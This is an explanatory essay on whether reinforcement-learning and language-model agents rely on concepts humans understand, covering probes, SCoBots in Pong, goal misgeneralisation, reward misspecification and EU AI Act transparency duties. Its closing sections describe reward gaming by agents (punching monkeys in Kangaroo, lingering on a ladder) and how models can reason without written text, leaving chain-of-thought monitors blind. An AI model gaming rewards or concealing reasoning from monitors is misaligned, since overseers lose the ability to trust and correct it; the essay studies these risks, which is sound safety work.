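An agent may represent a human concept and still fail to act on it as people would. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) compared what probes could detect in AlphaZero with what it did in the board game Hex. By the end of training, AlphaZero could use all the concepts that help a player win. But it still played moves that could not affect the outcome in 25% of the tests of whether it would avoid them. The study concludes that a concept useful to people can matter less to an agent that plays extremely well.

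Probes can also miss a concept altogether. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a single direction in the network's activations, and acknowledge that their method may miss concepts stored in a more complicated form.

Learned abstractions can also be hard to understand when they include each human concept but relate those concepts in ways people don't expect. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to rise as the other falls. But below the surface, both can shrink at once, which the traveller can't explain without a concept of depth.

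Parisini and colleagues turn this into a test. Let $Z_{12}$ be the similarity between two human concepts in a model, and let $S_{1j}$ and $S_{2j}$ be the similarities between each of them and a feature $j$ that the researchers extracted without labels. The three are frustrated if

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{12}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_{1j}\,S_{2j})$$

Suppose the docking robot's designers list the concepts "wall on the left" and "wall on the right". In a large room these rarely occur together, so their similarity is negative. If the robot has learned a feature that responds to narrow corridors, that feature is similar to both concepts, so the product of its similarities to them is positive. This difference in sign, called frustration, suggests that the designers' list lacks a concept. Parisini and colleagues measure similarity in a way that gives more weight to differences that affect the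 model's answer. The ordinary geometric measure did not reliably detect frustration.

On artificial data, concept bottlenecks were less accurate under this kind of conflict than when the hidden concept reinforced the known ones, while unrestricted models showed no such drop. The researchers also trained bottlenecks to detect sarcasm in 28,000 headlines. Positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, but intensity goes with both. Adding intensity to the list of concepts reduced the frustration between the other two, and an experiment on photographs of gulls and terns had a similar result. The evidence is thin, since both results only just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.0488) and came from ten training runs with overlapping data. The researchers had also left out a concept that they already knew, and none of the models was a reinforcement-learning agent. Still, when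 features are labelled one at a time, there is a risk that every label could be right and a person could still misunderstand how the features work together.

### Labels added after learning

When people label an agent's abstractions after training, some remain unlabelled, whereas a concept bottleneck that doesn't leak uses only the concepts on its list. In the Sokoban agent, 21 of the 96 channels were unlabelled, and in AlphaZero's later layers, so was most of what the researchers found. The unlabelled part may matter little on average but still determine what the agent does in an unusual situation.

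Recovered labels can also go out of date. An engineer who labelled AlphaZero's "threats" midway through training would have had a less accurate label by the end, even though the network had become better at chess.

Designers can still use such labels for repairs despite both problems. The Sokoban researchers understood only part of their network when they adapted it to a larger board, but they could see at once whether the change had worked. A regulator who wants assurance that an agent has no dangerous abstraction is in a much worse position, because a probe may find nothing only because it tested for the wrong concept.

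## What can go wrong when nobody understands the abstraction?

An agent can earn a high score by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts reward in training but isn't what its designers meant it to use. They may not notice until conditions change. In their slides for *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Stammer and Kersting conclude from such cases that reinforcement-learning agents "must rely on human understandable concepts". Their main example is the video game Pong.

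### An agent that watched its opponent

In Pong, two players slide paddles up and down at opposite sides of the screen to return a ball, and each scores when the other misses. The final result is the difference in points, from −21 to 21. For the paper behind the slides, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents called SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), which choose each action in three steps:

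1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size.
2. Functions that people wrote turn this list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A decision tree uses the relations and properties to choose the action.

Neural networks are easier to train than trees, so the researchers first trained a small network on the relations and then distilled it into the tree. An expert can delete objects, relations or actions that seem irrelevant, and can use the relations to define extra rewards. Delfosse and colleagues call an agent with such help "guided". These are average scores after 20 million frames of training:

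| Game | Ordinary deep agent | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 161 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 | 4 |
| Freeway | 34 | 33 | 33 | 30 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
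| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

The SCoBots mostly matched or beat the deep agents, but the training was short. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) trained deep agents for ten times as long, and these scored 13,525 in Kangaroo and 8,588 in Asterix. The SCoBots also benefited from an extractor that made almost no mistakes because it read the objects from the game's memory. Guidance could hurt as well as help. In Boxing, the guided agent scored 28 points less than the unguided one, perhaps because the experts had deleted something useful.

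The researchers traced the unguided Pong agent's decision through its tree and found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent was largely ignoring the ball. This worked because the game makes the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the opponent's vertical position and the ball's was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's position may even be more reliable than the ball's.

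To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The SCoBot and the ordinary deep agents all fell to the level of random play. Heat maps of the deep agents had not revealed this problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as a designer would hope, but a heat map doesn't show how an agent uses what it highlights.

The researchers fixed this simply by deleting the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible. It did no worse in the normal game, scoring 17.5 compared with the unguided agent's 17.2.

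### Why the score did not give it away

Suppose one policy moves the paddle towards the ball's height $b$, and another moves it towards the opponent's height $e$. If $e = b$ in every state the agent meets in training, the two policies take the same actions and earn the same return there, so the training reward cannot distinguish them.

In practice the match is rarely perfect, but a few exceptions may not be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out how rare they have to be. Suppose every return lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels can distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, a different goal that usually calls for the same behaviour. A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on these, so

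$$\text{average loss in training} \le \alpha$$

Training never finds exactly the best policy. If it stops anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may stop at the proxy policy. Now suppose that a fraction $\beta$ of levels are of the distinguishing kind after deployment, and that pursuing the proxy costs more than $C$ on each. Then

$$\text{average loss after deployment} > \beta C$$

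With $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.8$, an agent could be within 0.01 of the best return in training and lose more than 0.8 afterwards. The theorem shows only that training can end this way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a similar proof for two goals that have exactly the same optimal policies throughout training.

The agent's own habits can also create such coincidences, so designers may look for them in the training levels and find none. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls this policy confounding. Suppose a light at the start of a corridor shows the docking robot whether the left or right dock is working, and the robot then drives along the wall on that side. From then on, the robot's position carries the same information as the light, so it can forget the light and go to the dock on its own side. If somebody then pushes it across the corridor,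 it will go to the wrong dock. A later paper, *Breaking Habits* (2025), describes such habits as effective only along the paths the agent usually takes.

### Moved coins and easier games

The best-known shortcut of this kind comes from CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels that varied in almost every other respect but always had the coin, the only source of reward, at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities but uses them for something its designers did not intend.

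Sometimes training leaves the right behaviour ambiguous. Researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake only if the designers cared about lines rather than yellow things, and the training gave the agent no way to know which they meant.

A little variety of the right kind in training can help a lot. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find a coin anywhere in the level after training with coins spread over only its rightmost fifth. But the amount needed varies by task. In two of the three maze games that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, standard training went wrong until about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals.

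Blüml and colleagues looked for shortcuts on a larger scale, with a collection of more than 224 changes to Atari games. Most of the changes make a game easier or alter only its appearance, so a drop in score is hard to blame on added difficulty. They tested agents on 17 games without retraining them. This table gives some of the scores before and after a change for two kinds of deep agent, one trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, and the other with IMPALA, which also had a more complex network:

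| Change | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|
| Pong: the opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: the cars on the road stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing: the player's figure is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: the paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Kangaroo: there are no dangers | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

About 130 people also each played one of 15 games and then a changed version of it. Their average scores rose in 13 games and fell in two, while IMPALA's fell by more than half in ten. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because people had 15 minutes with the changed game and could learn as they played. But people had practised the original for only 10 to 15 minutes, while the agents had trained on 200 million frames, which is more than 900 hours of play at normal speed.

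### From these cases to "must"

The argument for requiring human concepts can be put like this:

1. Agents that learn freely often rely on shortcuts.
2. A high reward in training doesn't reveal a shortcut, and heat maps may not either.
3. If the agent's concepts are readable, an expert can see the shortcut and remove it.
4. Agents must therefore rely on concepts that people understand.

There is good evidence that shortcuts are common and that training reward can hide them, but it is less clear that human concepts are the remedy. The SCoBot that followed its opponent used only human concepts, including the easily understood "vertical distance between the paddles." These concepts exposed the shortcut but did not prevent it. IMPALA's opaque network, on the other hand, lost only three points when the opponent stood still. So understandable abstractions are neither necessary nor sufficient for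 avoiding a shortcut. The Pong case does support the claim about designers, who found and repaired the fault much more easily because they could read the policy.

Some of the failures come from the goal the agent was given rather than from its abstractions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misspecification, where developers give the system an imperfect proxy for what they want, from goal misgeneralisation, where the system draws the wrong lesson from its training. Kangaroo is a case of misspecification. The designers want the mother to reach her child, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents tend to stay on the ground floor and punch. Such an agent has learned the scoring correctly. The zeros for Kangaroo in the table above are therefore poor evidence of a shortcut, since removing the monkeys also removes the points that the agents had learned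 to earn.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a similar case in Montezuma's Revenge, where a learned model rewarded the agent for reaching states from which success was likely, including the top of a ladder on the way to a key. Finishing the level would have ended the rewards, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. An engineer could understand every feature of the agent's policy and find nothing wrong, because the reward was what needed fixing.

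Readable concepts make a new reward easier to write, but the reward can still be wrong. Delfosse and colleagues rewarded the kangaroo for moving towards her child, and the guided agent then completed the level. In Skiing, however, where the player has to pass between pairs of flags, their first extra reward depended on the distance to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. Although the formula was readable, the mistake showed up only in the agent's behaviour. The researchers then added a reward for speed.

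Varied tests would have caught the Pong shortcut only if somebody had thought of the right one. Hiding the opponent takes no knowledge of how the agent works inside, and it exposed the shortcut in the deep agents as clearly as in the SCoBot. But Pong had been a standard test for years, and Delfosse and colleagues tried this change only after reading the tree. Nobody had to read the policy in CoinRun, because the researchers deliberately built a coincidence into the training levels and then removed it. Reading a policy is therefore most valuable for suggesting what to test.

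A readable policy won't always suggest what to check. The paddle distance stood out because it was a strange thing to rely on. If a CoinRun agent had a readable tree, it might contain rules such as "jump if there is an obstacle ahead, otherwise move right". These rules are sensible for levels that run from left to right, so a reader would have to notice that they don't mention the coin. Readers can notice this kind of fault. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a grid game where the goal and the lava never moved during training. The researchers saw from the agent's tree that it had solved only that one layout, and it did get stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. However, the game was designed to test for this fault, so they knew what to look for.

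A readable agent may also still rely on shortcuts. In Blüml and colleagues' tests, SCoBots lost less performance than any other kind of agent, about 20% overall, and were hardly affected by changes of colour, but they lost more than 30% in six of the 15 games where people were also tested. The tree is also only as trustworthy as the objects it receives. It would still contain the word "ball" if a learned extractor recognised the ball by some accident of the background.

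Explanations added afterwards are a weaker substitute for abstractions that people can understand. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people had to say which of four goals, such as surviving or eating dots, an agent was pursuing. They were right 53% of the time when given explanations based on similar situations from a dataset. When given one kind of heat map, they consistently mistook the agent's goal for a different one.

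### Tests, proofs and limits

Designers don't need to understand an abstraction if they can find out what the agent will do in some other way, or prevent its most harmful behaviour. The most direct way to find out is to test the agent under changed conditions. Such tests provide evidence about the whole agent, including parts that no one can describe, but only for conditions like those tested. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them to study whether people can predict an agent's behaviour from how it was trained. It covers more than 100 ways of training, with agents from each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

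Part of the search for revealing conditions can be automated. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used methods that keep selecting the levels on which the agent has the most regret, meaning the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

An agent's regret on a level $\theta$ is the gap between its expected return $V$ and the best possible expected return on that level. An agent that ignores the cheese in a maze and runs to the usual corner has high regret wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so it gets more of those levels to train on. This doesn't require anyone to know that the agent is using the corner as a proxy. An ideal policy has zero regret on every level, so an agent whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum has at most $\varepsilon$ regret on any of the available levels, however common they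 become after deployment.

Real methods fall short of this ideal. The strongest version in their experiments generalised correctly even when only one training level in 100,000 was revealing, but it needed a program that could solve each level exactly. With estimated regret, it did worse than standard training in a game with keys and chests. All the methods need a reward that is right on the unusual levels, and a level generator that can produce them. In Pong, a generator that varied the ball's speed but always kept the opponent at the ball's height would never expose the shortcut. People have to decide what the generator may vary, and they usually do so using human concepts.

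Another approach lets the agent keep learning after conditions change. According to *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in levels with moved coins generalised correctly, even though it received no reward information there. This is useful if the designers can access the new conditions before anything serious can go wrong.

Formal verification can give a stronger assurance than tests because it covers every state in a given range. For Pong, an engineer could ask the software to prove that the agent's choice doesn't depend on the opponent's height:

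$$\pi(b, p, e) = \pi(b, p, e') \quad\text{for all } b, p, e, e'$$

where $p$ is the height of the agent's own paddle. A policy that follows the opponent would fail, and the software would return a pair of states that proves it. No one would have to read the policy. But the engineer must already suspect the opponent. As with the question about the lander's height, she also needs readable inputs, so for an agent that sees only pixels she would first have to define what counts as a ball.

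The range of states matters too. She might ask whether the paddle always moves towards the ball and, to save time, include only states that occur in normal play. The opponent is nearly level with the ball in all of those, so a policy that relies on it could pass. And, as Kohler and colleagues found, verification suits small policies best. (Delfosse and colleagues made their trees with VIPER, a method from research on verifiable policies.)

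Designers can also limit what an agent may do. A simple program between the docking robot and its motors could brake whenever an obstacle is too close, whatever the robot's abstractions are. "Too close" has to allow for the distance the robot needs to stop. At speed $v$ with braking deceleration $a$, this is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A robot moving at 1 metre per second that can slow by 0.5 metres per second each second needs 1 metre to stop. If its program starts braking only when the robot is half a metre from an obstacle, the robot will hit the obstacle even though the program worked as written.

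If the distance is right and the sensor works, the limit protects against collisions with anything the sensor detects. It doesn't make the robot better at its job, and a robot that has learned a bad route may keep braking in front of the same chair. A limit wouldn't have helped in Pong either, because losing a point breaks no rule. Somebody also has to state in advance what harm to prevent. That is easy for collisions and much harder for something like treating a customer unfairly, which no sensor measures.

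### What European law requires

*Article 13* of the European Union's AI Act requires the operation of systems it calls high-risk to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must also receive instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

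According to the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, on human oversight, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override it or stop it safely, and to remain aware that people tend to trust machines too much. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

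Both articles concern a system's output, its limits and the ability to intervene, and neither mentions its internal representations. A company could therefore probably comply even if nobody could name its agent's features, as long as it met these duties in other ways. A regulator might still argue that nobody can understand a particular system's limitations without knowing what it relies on, and the requirement for an "appropriate type and degree of transparency" leaves room for that argument.

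These rules do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. From those dates, the instructions will have to describe any "known or foreseeable" circumstance in which using the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A company that had discovered a shortcut with such effects would have to disclose the danger. If nobody had discovered it, the duty would apply only if the company should have foreseen the danger, which may depend on how hard it had looked.

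## Do agents that put their skills and reasoning into words or code settle the question?

Many current agents use a large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text, to decide what to do. Such an agent can write a skill as a program or a page of instructions, name it, and reuse it. It can also write out its reasoning before it acts. The agent thus labels its abstractions without needing an outside expert, so designers may seem to get both human concepts and the agent's own.

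### How an agent fills its own library

An influential early example is an agent that played the game Minecraft. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built it around GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The model's weights never changed, so the agent kept what it learned in a library of programs. It repeated this cycle:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's situation, such as making a stone shovel.
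2. GPT-4 reads the five stored skills whose descriptions best match the situation, then writes a program for the task.
3. The agent runs the program. GPT-4 reads the error messages and the game's feedback ("I need: 2 more planks") and revises the program, for up to four rounds.
4. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the agent has completed the task. This judgement takes the place of a reward.
5. If it has, GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a description of the program, and the agent stores the two together.

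A stored program is close to an option. Its code is the policy, and it stops when the code finishes. Its description largely determines when it may start, because the agent retrieves a program when the description fits the situation.

Voyager obtained 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. To test the library, the researchers put the agent in a new world with no possessions and gave it four unfamiliar tasks. With the library, it made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, after 19 rounds on average. Without it, the agent succeeded in two of three attempts and needed 36 rounds. AutoGPT, another agent, failed all 12 of its attempts at the four tasks, but completed four of 12 with Voyager's library.

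Systems from 2026 follow a similar cycle with more testing. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), the agent writes a file that defines what a skill does, and then any programs and tests the skill needs. If a skill has tests, it must pass them before the system adds it to the library. Skills that consist only of written instructions get weaker checks, such as a trial run.

Checking matters because self-written skills can make an agent worse. *SoK* (2026), a survey, reports that on the SkillsBench benchmark, agents with skills they had written themselves scored 1.3 percentage points lower on average than agents with no skills. Only one of the five configurations tested improved. The survey contrasts this with Voyager, which worked in a game where the agent could run each program and see what happened.

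The labels in these libraries still come from people, though indirectly. GPT-4 learned its words from human text, and Minecraft's designers named the game's objects. GPT-4 once wrote a program called "craftAcaciaAxe", because an acacia axe is a sensible idea. The game has no such item, and after an error message GPT-4 changed the program to make a wooden axe. Feedback can correct a borrowed concept, but an agent can store in the library only what it can express in words or code. An abstraction like the one behind AlphaZero's strange bishop move might never be stored there, even if the agent's network had learned it.

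### Names that the machine reads

A name can also help the machine itself. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a system that writes short programs to edit text, answer questions about scenes or draw figures. The system learns from examples of correct answers, not from reward, but its abstractions are reusable pieces of code, much like an agent's skills.

After the system has solved some tasks, a compression method looks for a piece of code $f$ that would make the whole collection of programs $P$ shorter:

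$$f^* = \arg\min_f \left(|f| + \sum_{p \in P} |\text{rewrite}_f(p)|\right)$$

The first term is the length of the new piece, and the second is the total length of the programs after they use it. For text editing, the method found an expression that matches *a*, *e*, *i*, *o* or *u*. The expression has nine symbols, so ten copies take up 90 symbols. Defining it once and referring to it by a single symbol each time reduces the total to 19. The formula doesn't measure whether the piece means anything to a person, and the method named this one "fn_42".

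A language model then named fn_42 "vowel_regex" and wrote a description, based on examples of how the programs used it. The next column of functions could build on that name, for example by describing a consonant as anything that isn't a vowel.

Grand and colleagues compared a language model with no library, one with numbered functions and one with named functions. These are the average shares of test tasks solved over three runs:

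| Library | Text editing | Scene questions | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| Numbered functions | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
| Named and described functions | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |

Numbered functions made Codex much worse at editing text, and naming them recovered less than half of the loss. The small gain on scene questions could easily be chance, since results varied much more than that between runs. So the experiment shows that names can make an abstraction more usable, but not that Codex does better with a named library than with none. Codex is an early-generation model, and newer ones may be better at working out what an unnamed function does.

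Although the numbered functions hindered a program that used their names, they helped a search program that tries combinations of functions and ignores language. When Grand and colleagues added the numbered library to the original functions, the search program's success rate rose from 22% to 51% on the text-editing tasks and from 1% to 31% on the drawing tasks.

This limits the earlier renaming argument, which assumed that the policy could be adjusted to match any new set of codes. A language model's weights already connect "vowel" with many facts about spelling, but connect "fn_42" with almost nothing. Changing the name therefore changes the model's input in a way that can change its actions. If someone swapped the two terms throughout the training text and retrained the model, "fn_42" would be the helpful name. A name matters to a model only because of what the model has learned, and the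 same is true for people.

Even designers who care only about performance therefore have a reason to want clear names, but only as long as the agent's model depends on human language to use its skills.

### Does the name fit the skill?

A convincing name can be wrong. In the drawing library, two functions that draw polygons got names about moving and rotating, which barely describe the result. The description of one also wrongly states that the length changes. The model wrote its descriptions one after another, so it sometimes repeated a statement about one function in the description of another, where it was false. Grand and colleagues blame errors like these for the fact that names did not improve results in drawing.

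Voyager tests whether a program completes a task, but has no separate test of whether the description fits the program. The task test can also be wrong. The second copy of GPT-4, which judges whether the task is complete, sometimes failed to recognise spider string in the inventory as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

A program can also pass its tests and still have a misleading name. Suppose a language-model agent practises on the usual CoinRun levels, where the coin is at the right-hand end, and writes a program called "collectCoin" that runs to that end. The program passes every test on those levels, but an agent that later reads only the name will also choose it for levels with the coin elsewhere. If the same model writes the program, the name and the tests, all three may contain the same mistaken assumption.

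An engineer can find this fault by reading the code, which never checks where the coin is. She can then change the program and rerun it, as Emunds and colleagues did with the rules GPT-4o wrote for NEXUS.

Such checks become harder as the library grows. According to *SkillVine* (2026), Song and Wei found that expanding a small library to 202 skills could reduce an agent's performance by up to 21%. Up to 68% of the decline came from agents choosing unsuitable skills more often. An accurate description can still cause this problem if it doesn't distinguish its skill from the other 201.

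One response is to rely less on descriptions. *Selm* (2026) records how useful each skill has been and how much confidence it deserves, and uses this record to decide which skills to retrieve, change or keep. But a shortcut can have an excellent record until conditions change. *SkillLens* (2026) concludes that human developers must still compare how different versions of a skill behave in practice and weigh improvements against new failures.

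Even if every skill had a perfect name, the skill library would explain only part of the agent's policy. A language model with billions of weights chooses which skill to run, and a reader can't tell why it chose a particular skill unless its written reasoning shows the reason.

### What written reasoning can leave out

Language models write out intermediate steps because they can do only a limited amount of thinking in one step of computation (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). To solve a harder problem, a model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input for the next step. Researchers call this text a chain of thought.

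On a hard enough problem, the text is therefore part of the computation, not just a commentary on it. That makes it better evidence of how the model reached its answer than an explanation from a second model, as in Lipton's example. OpenAI found in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and final answers.

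But if the model can solve the problem without writing anything, its text doesn't have to contain the steps that led to the answer. Suppose the docking robot uses a language model and writes "I'll take the left corridor because it is shorter". If comparing two corridors is easy for the model, it might have chosen the left one because of a light at the entrance and still written the same sentence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, therefore recommends monitoring written reasoning alongside other safety methods. It warns that monitoring written reasoning misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

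The more a model can do without writing, therefore, the more its text could omit. This ability has grown quickly. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models by the time a strong student would need for the hardest mathematics problems the models can solve without written working. The estimate is about 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and at most six minutes for the models tested before it.

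*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate estimate covering more kinds of task, finds that the tasks Astra completes half the time without written reasoning would probably take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. Using data up to April 2026, the same project had earlier forecast that models would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade.

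These results measure what a model can leave unwritten, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. Still, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

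The changes that make models more capable may also make their written reasoning harder to monitor. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's models reason better without writing out their reasoning when initial training makes them better at predicting text (lower perplexity). Some changes to a network's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. Wang, Low and colleagues call both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent.

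The basic aim of a language model's initial training is to predict text better, so a developer can't simply remove that aim the way Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from Pong.

### Thinking in vectors

Developers can also deliberately design a model to reason more in its internal numbers. In one design, called recurrent depth or a looped network, the model passes its internal vectors through the same layers several times before it produces the next word. Each pass can use the results of the previous one, so the model can take several steps of reasoning without writing any of them down.

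A rough calculation shows the attraction. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, each one it writes carries at most

$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits}$$

A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored with 16 bits, can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. The model can't use all of that capacity effectively, but it can keep several possibilities open where a sentence would usually commit it to one. However, a person who could have read the sentence would now have to interpret a list of 4,096 numbers.

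Without written reasoning, Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that require a series of steps, such as looking something up and using the answer to look up something else. If the model wrote out its reasoning, a reader could see each intermediate answer and find the one that was wrong, rather than seeing only the final answer. Researchers could use probes to look for the unwritten steps, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban, but they would first have to guess what those steps represent.

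It is disputed how much of this comes from Astra's design. According to the post *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI uses recurrent depth but attributes the model's lower monitorability to its greater capability. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that better text prediction consistently increases how much models can do without writing out their reasoning, and argues that looped designs can increase it further. If OpenAI is right about Astra, giving up recurrent depth wouldn't restore readable reasoning. But if the design contributed, developers could give up some performance to gain some readability.

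Regulators may at least learn whether developers are moving toward or away from reasoning that can be monitored. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that the 2025 position paper asked developers to measure and report how well their models' reasoning can be monitored, and that under the European Union's code of practice, developers make this report to the EU's AI Office.

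Training can also push in the other direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning $C$ is informative about its own output $Y$. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output:

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

Suppose the docking robot takes the left and right corridors equally often, so its choice has an uncertainty $H(Y)$ of 1 bit. If its reasoning always names the corridor it will take, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. If its reasoning gives no hint of the choice, the mutual information is 0.

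The method needs no human labels. It improved monitoring in three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less informative, and it helped monitors predict unsafe responses in models that hadn't been degraded. But a high score doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons are complete. The robot gets the full bit for saying "I'll take the left corridor" even if it doesn't mention the light that determined its choice.
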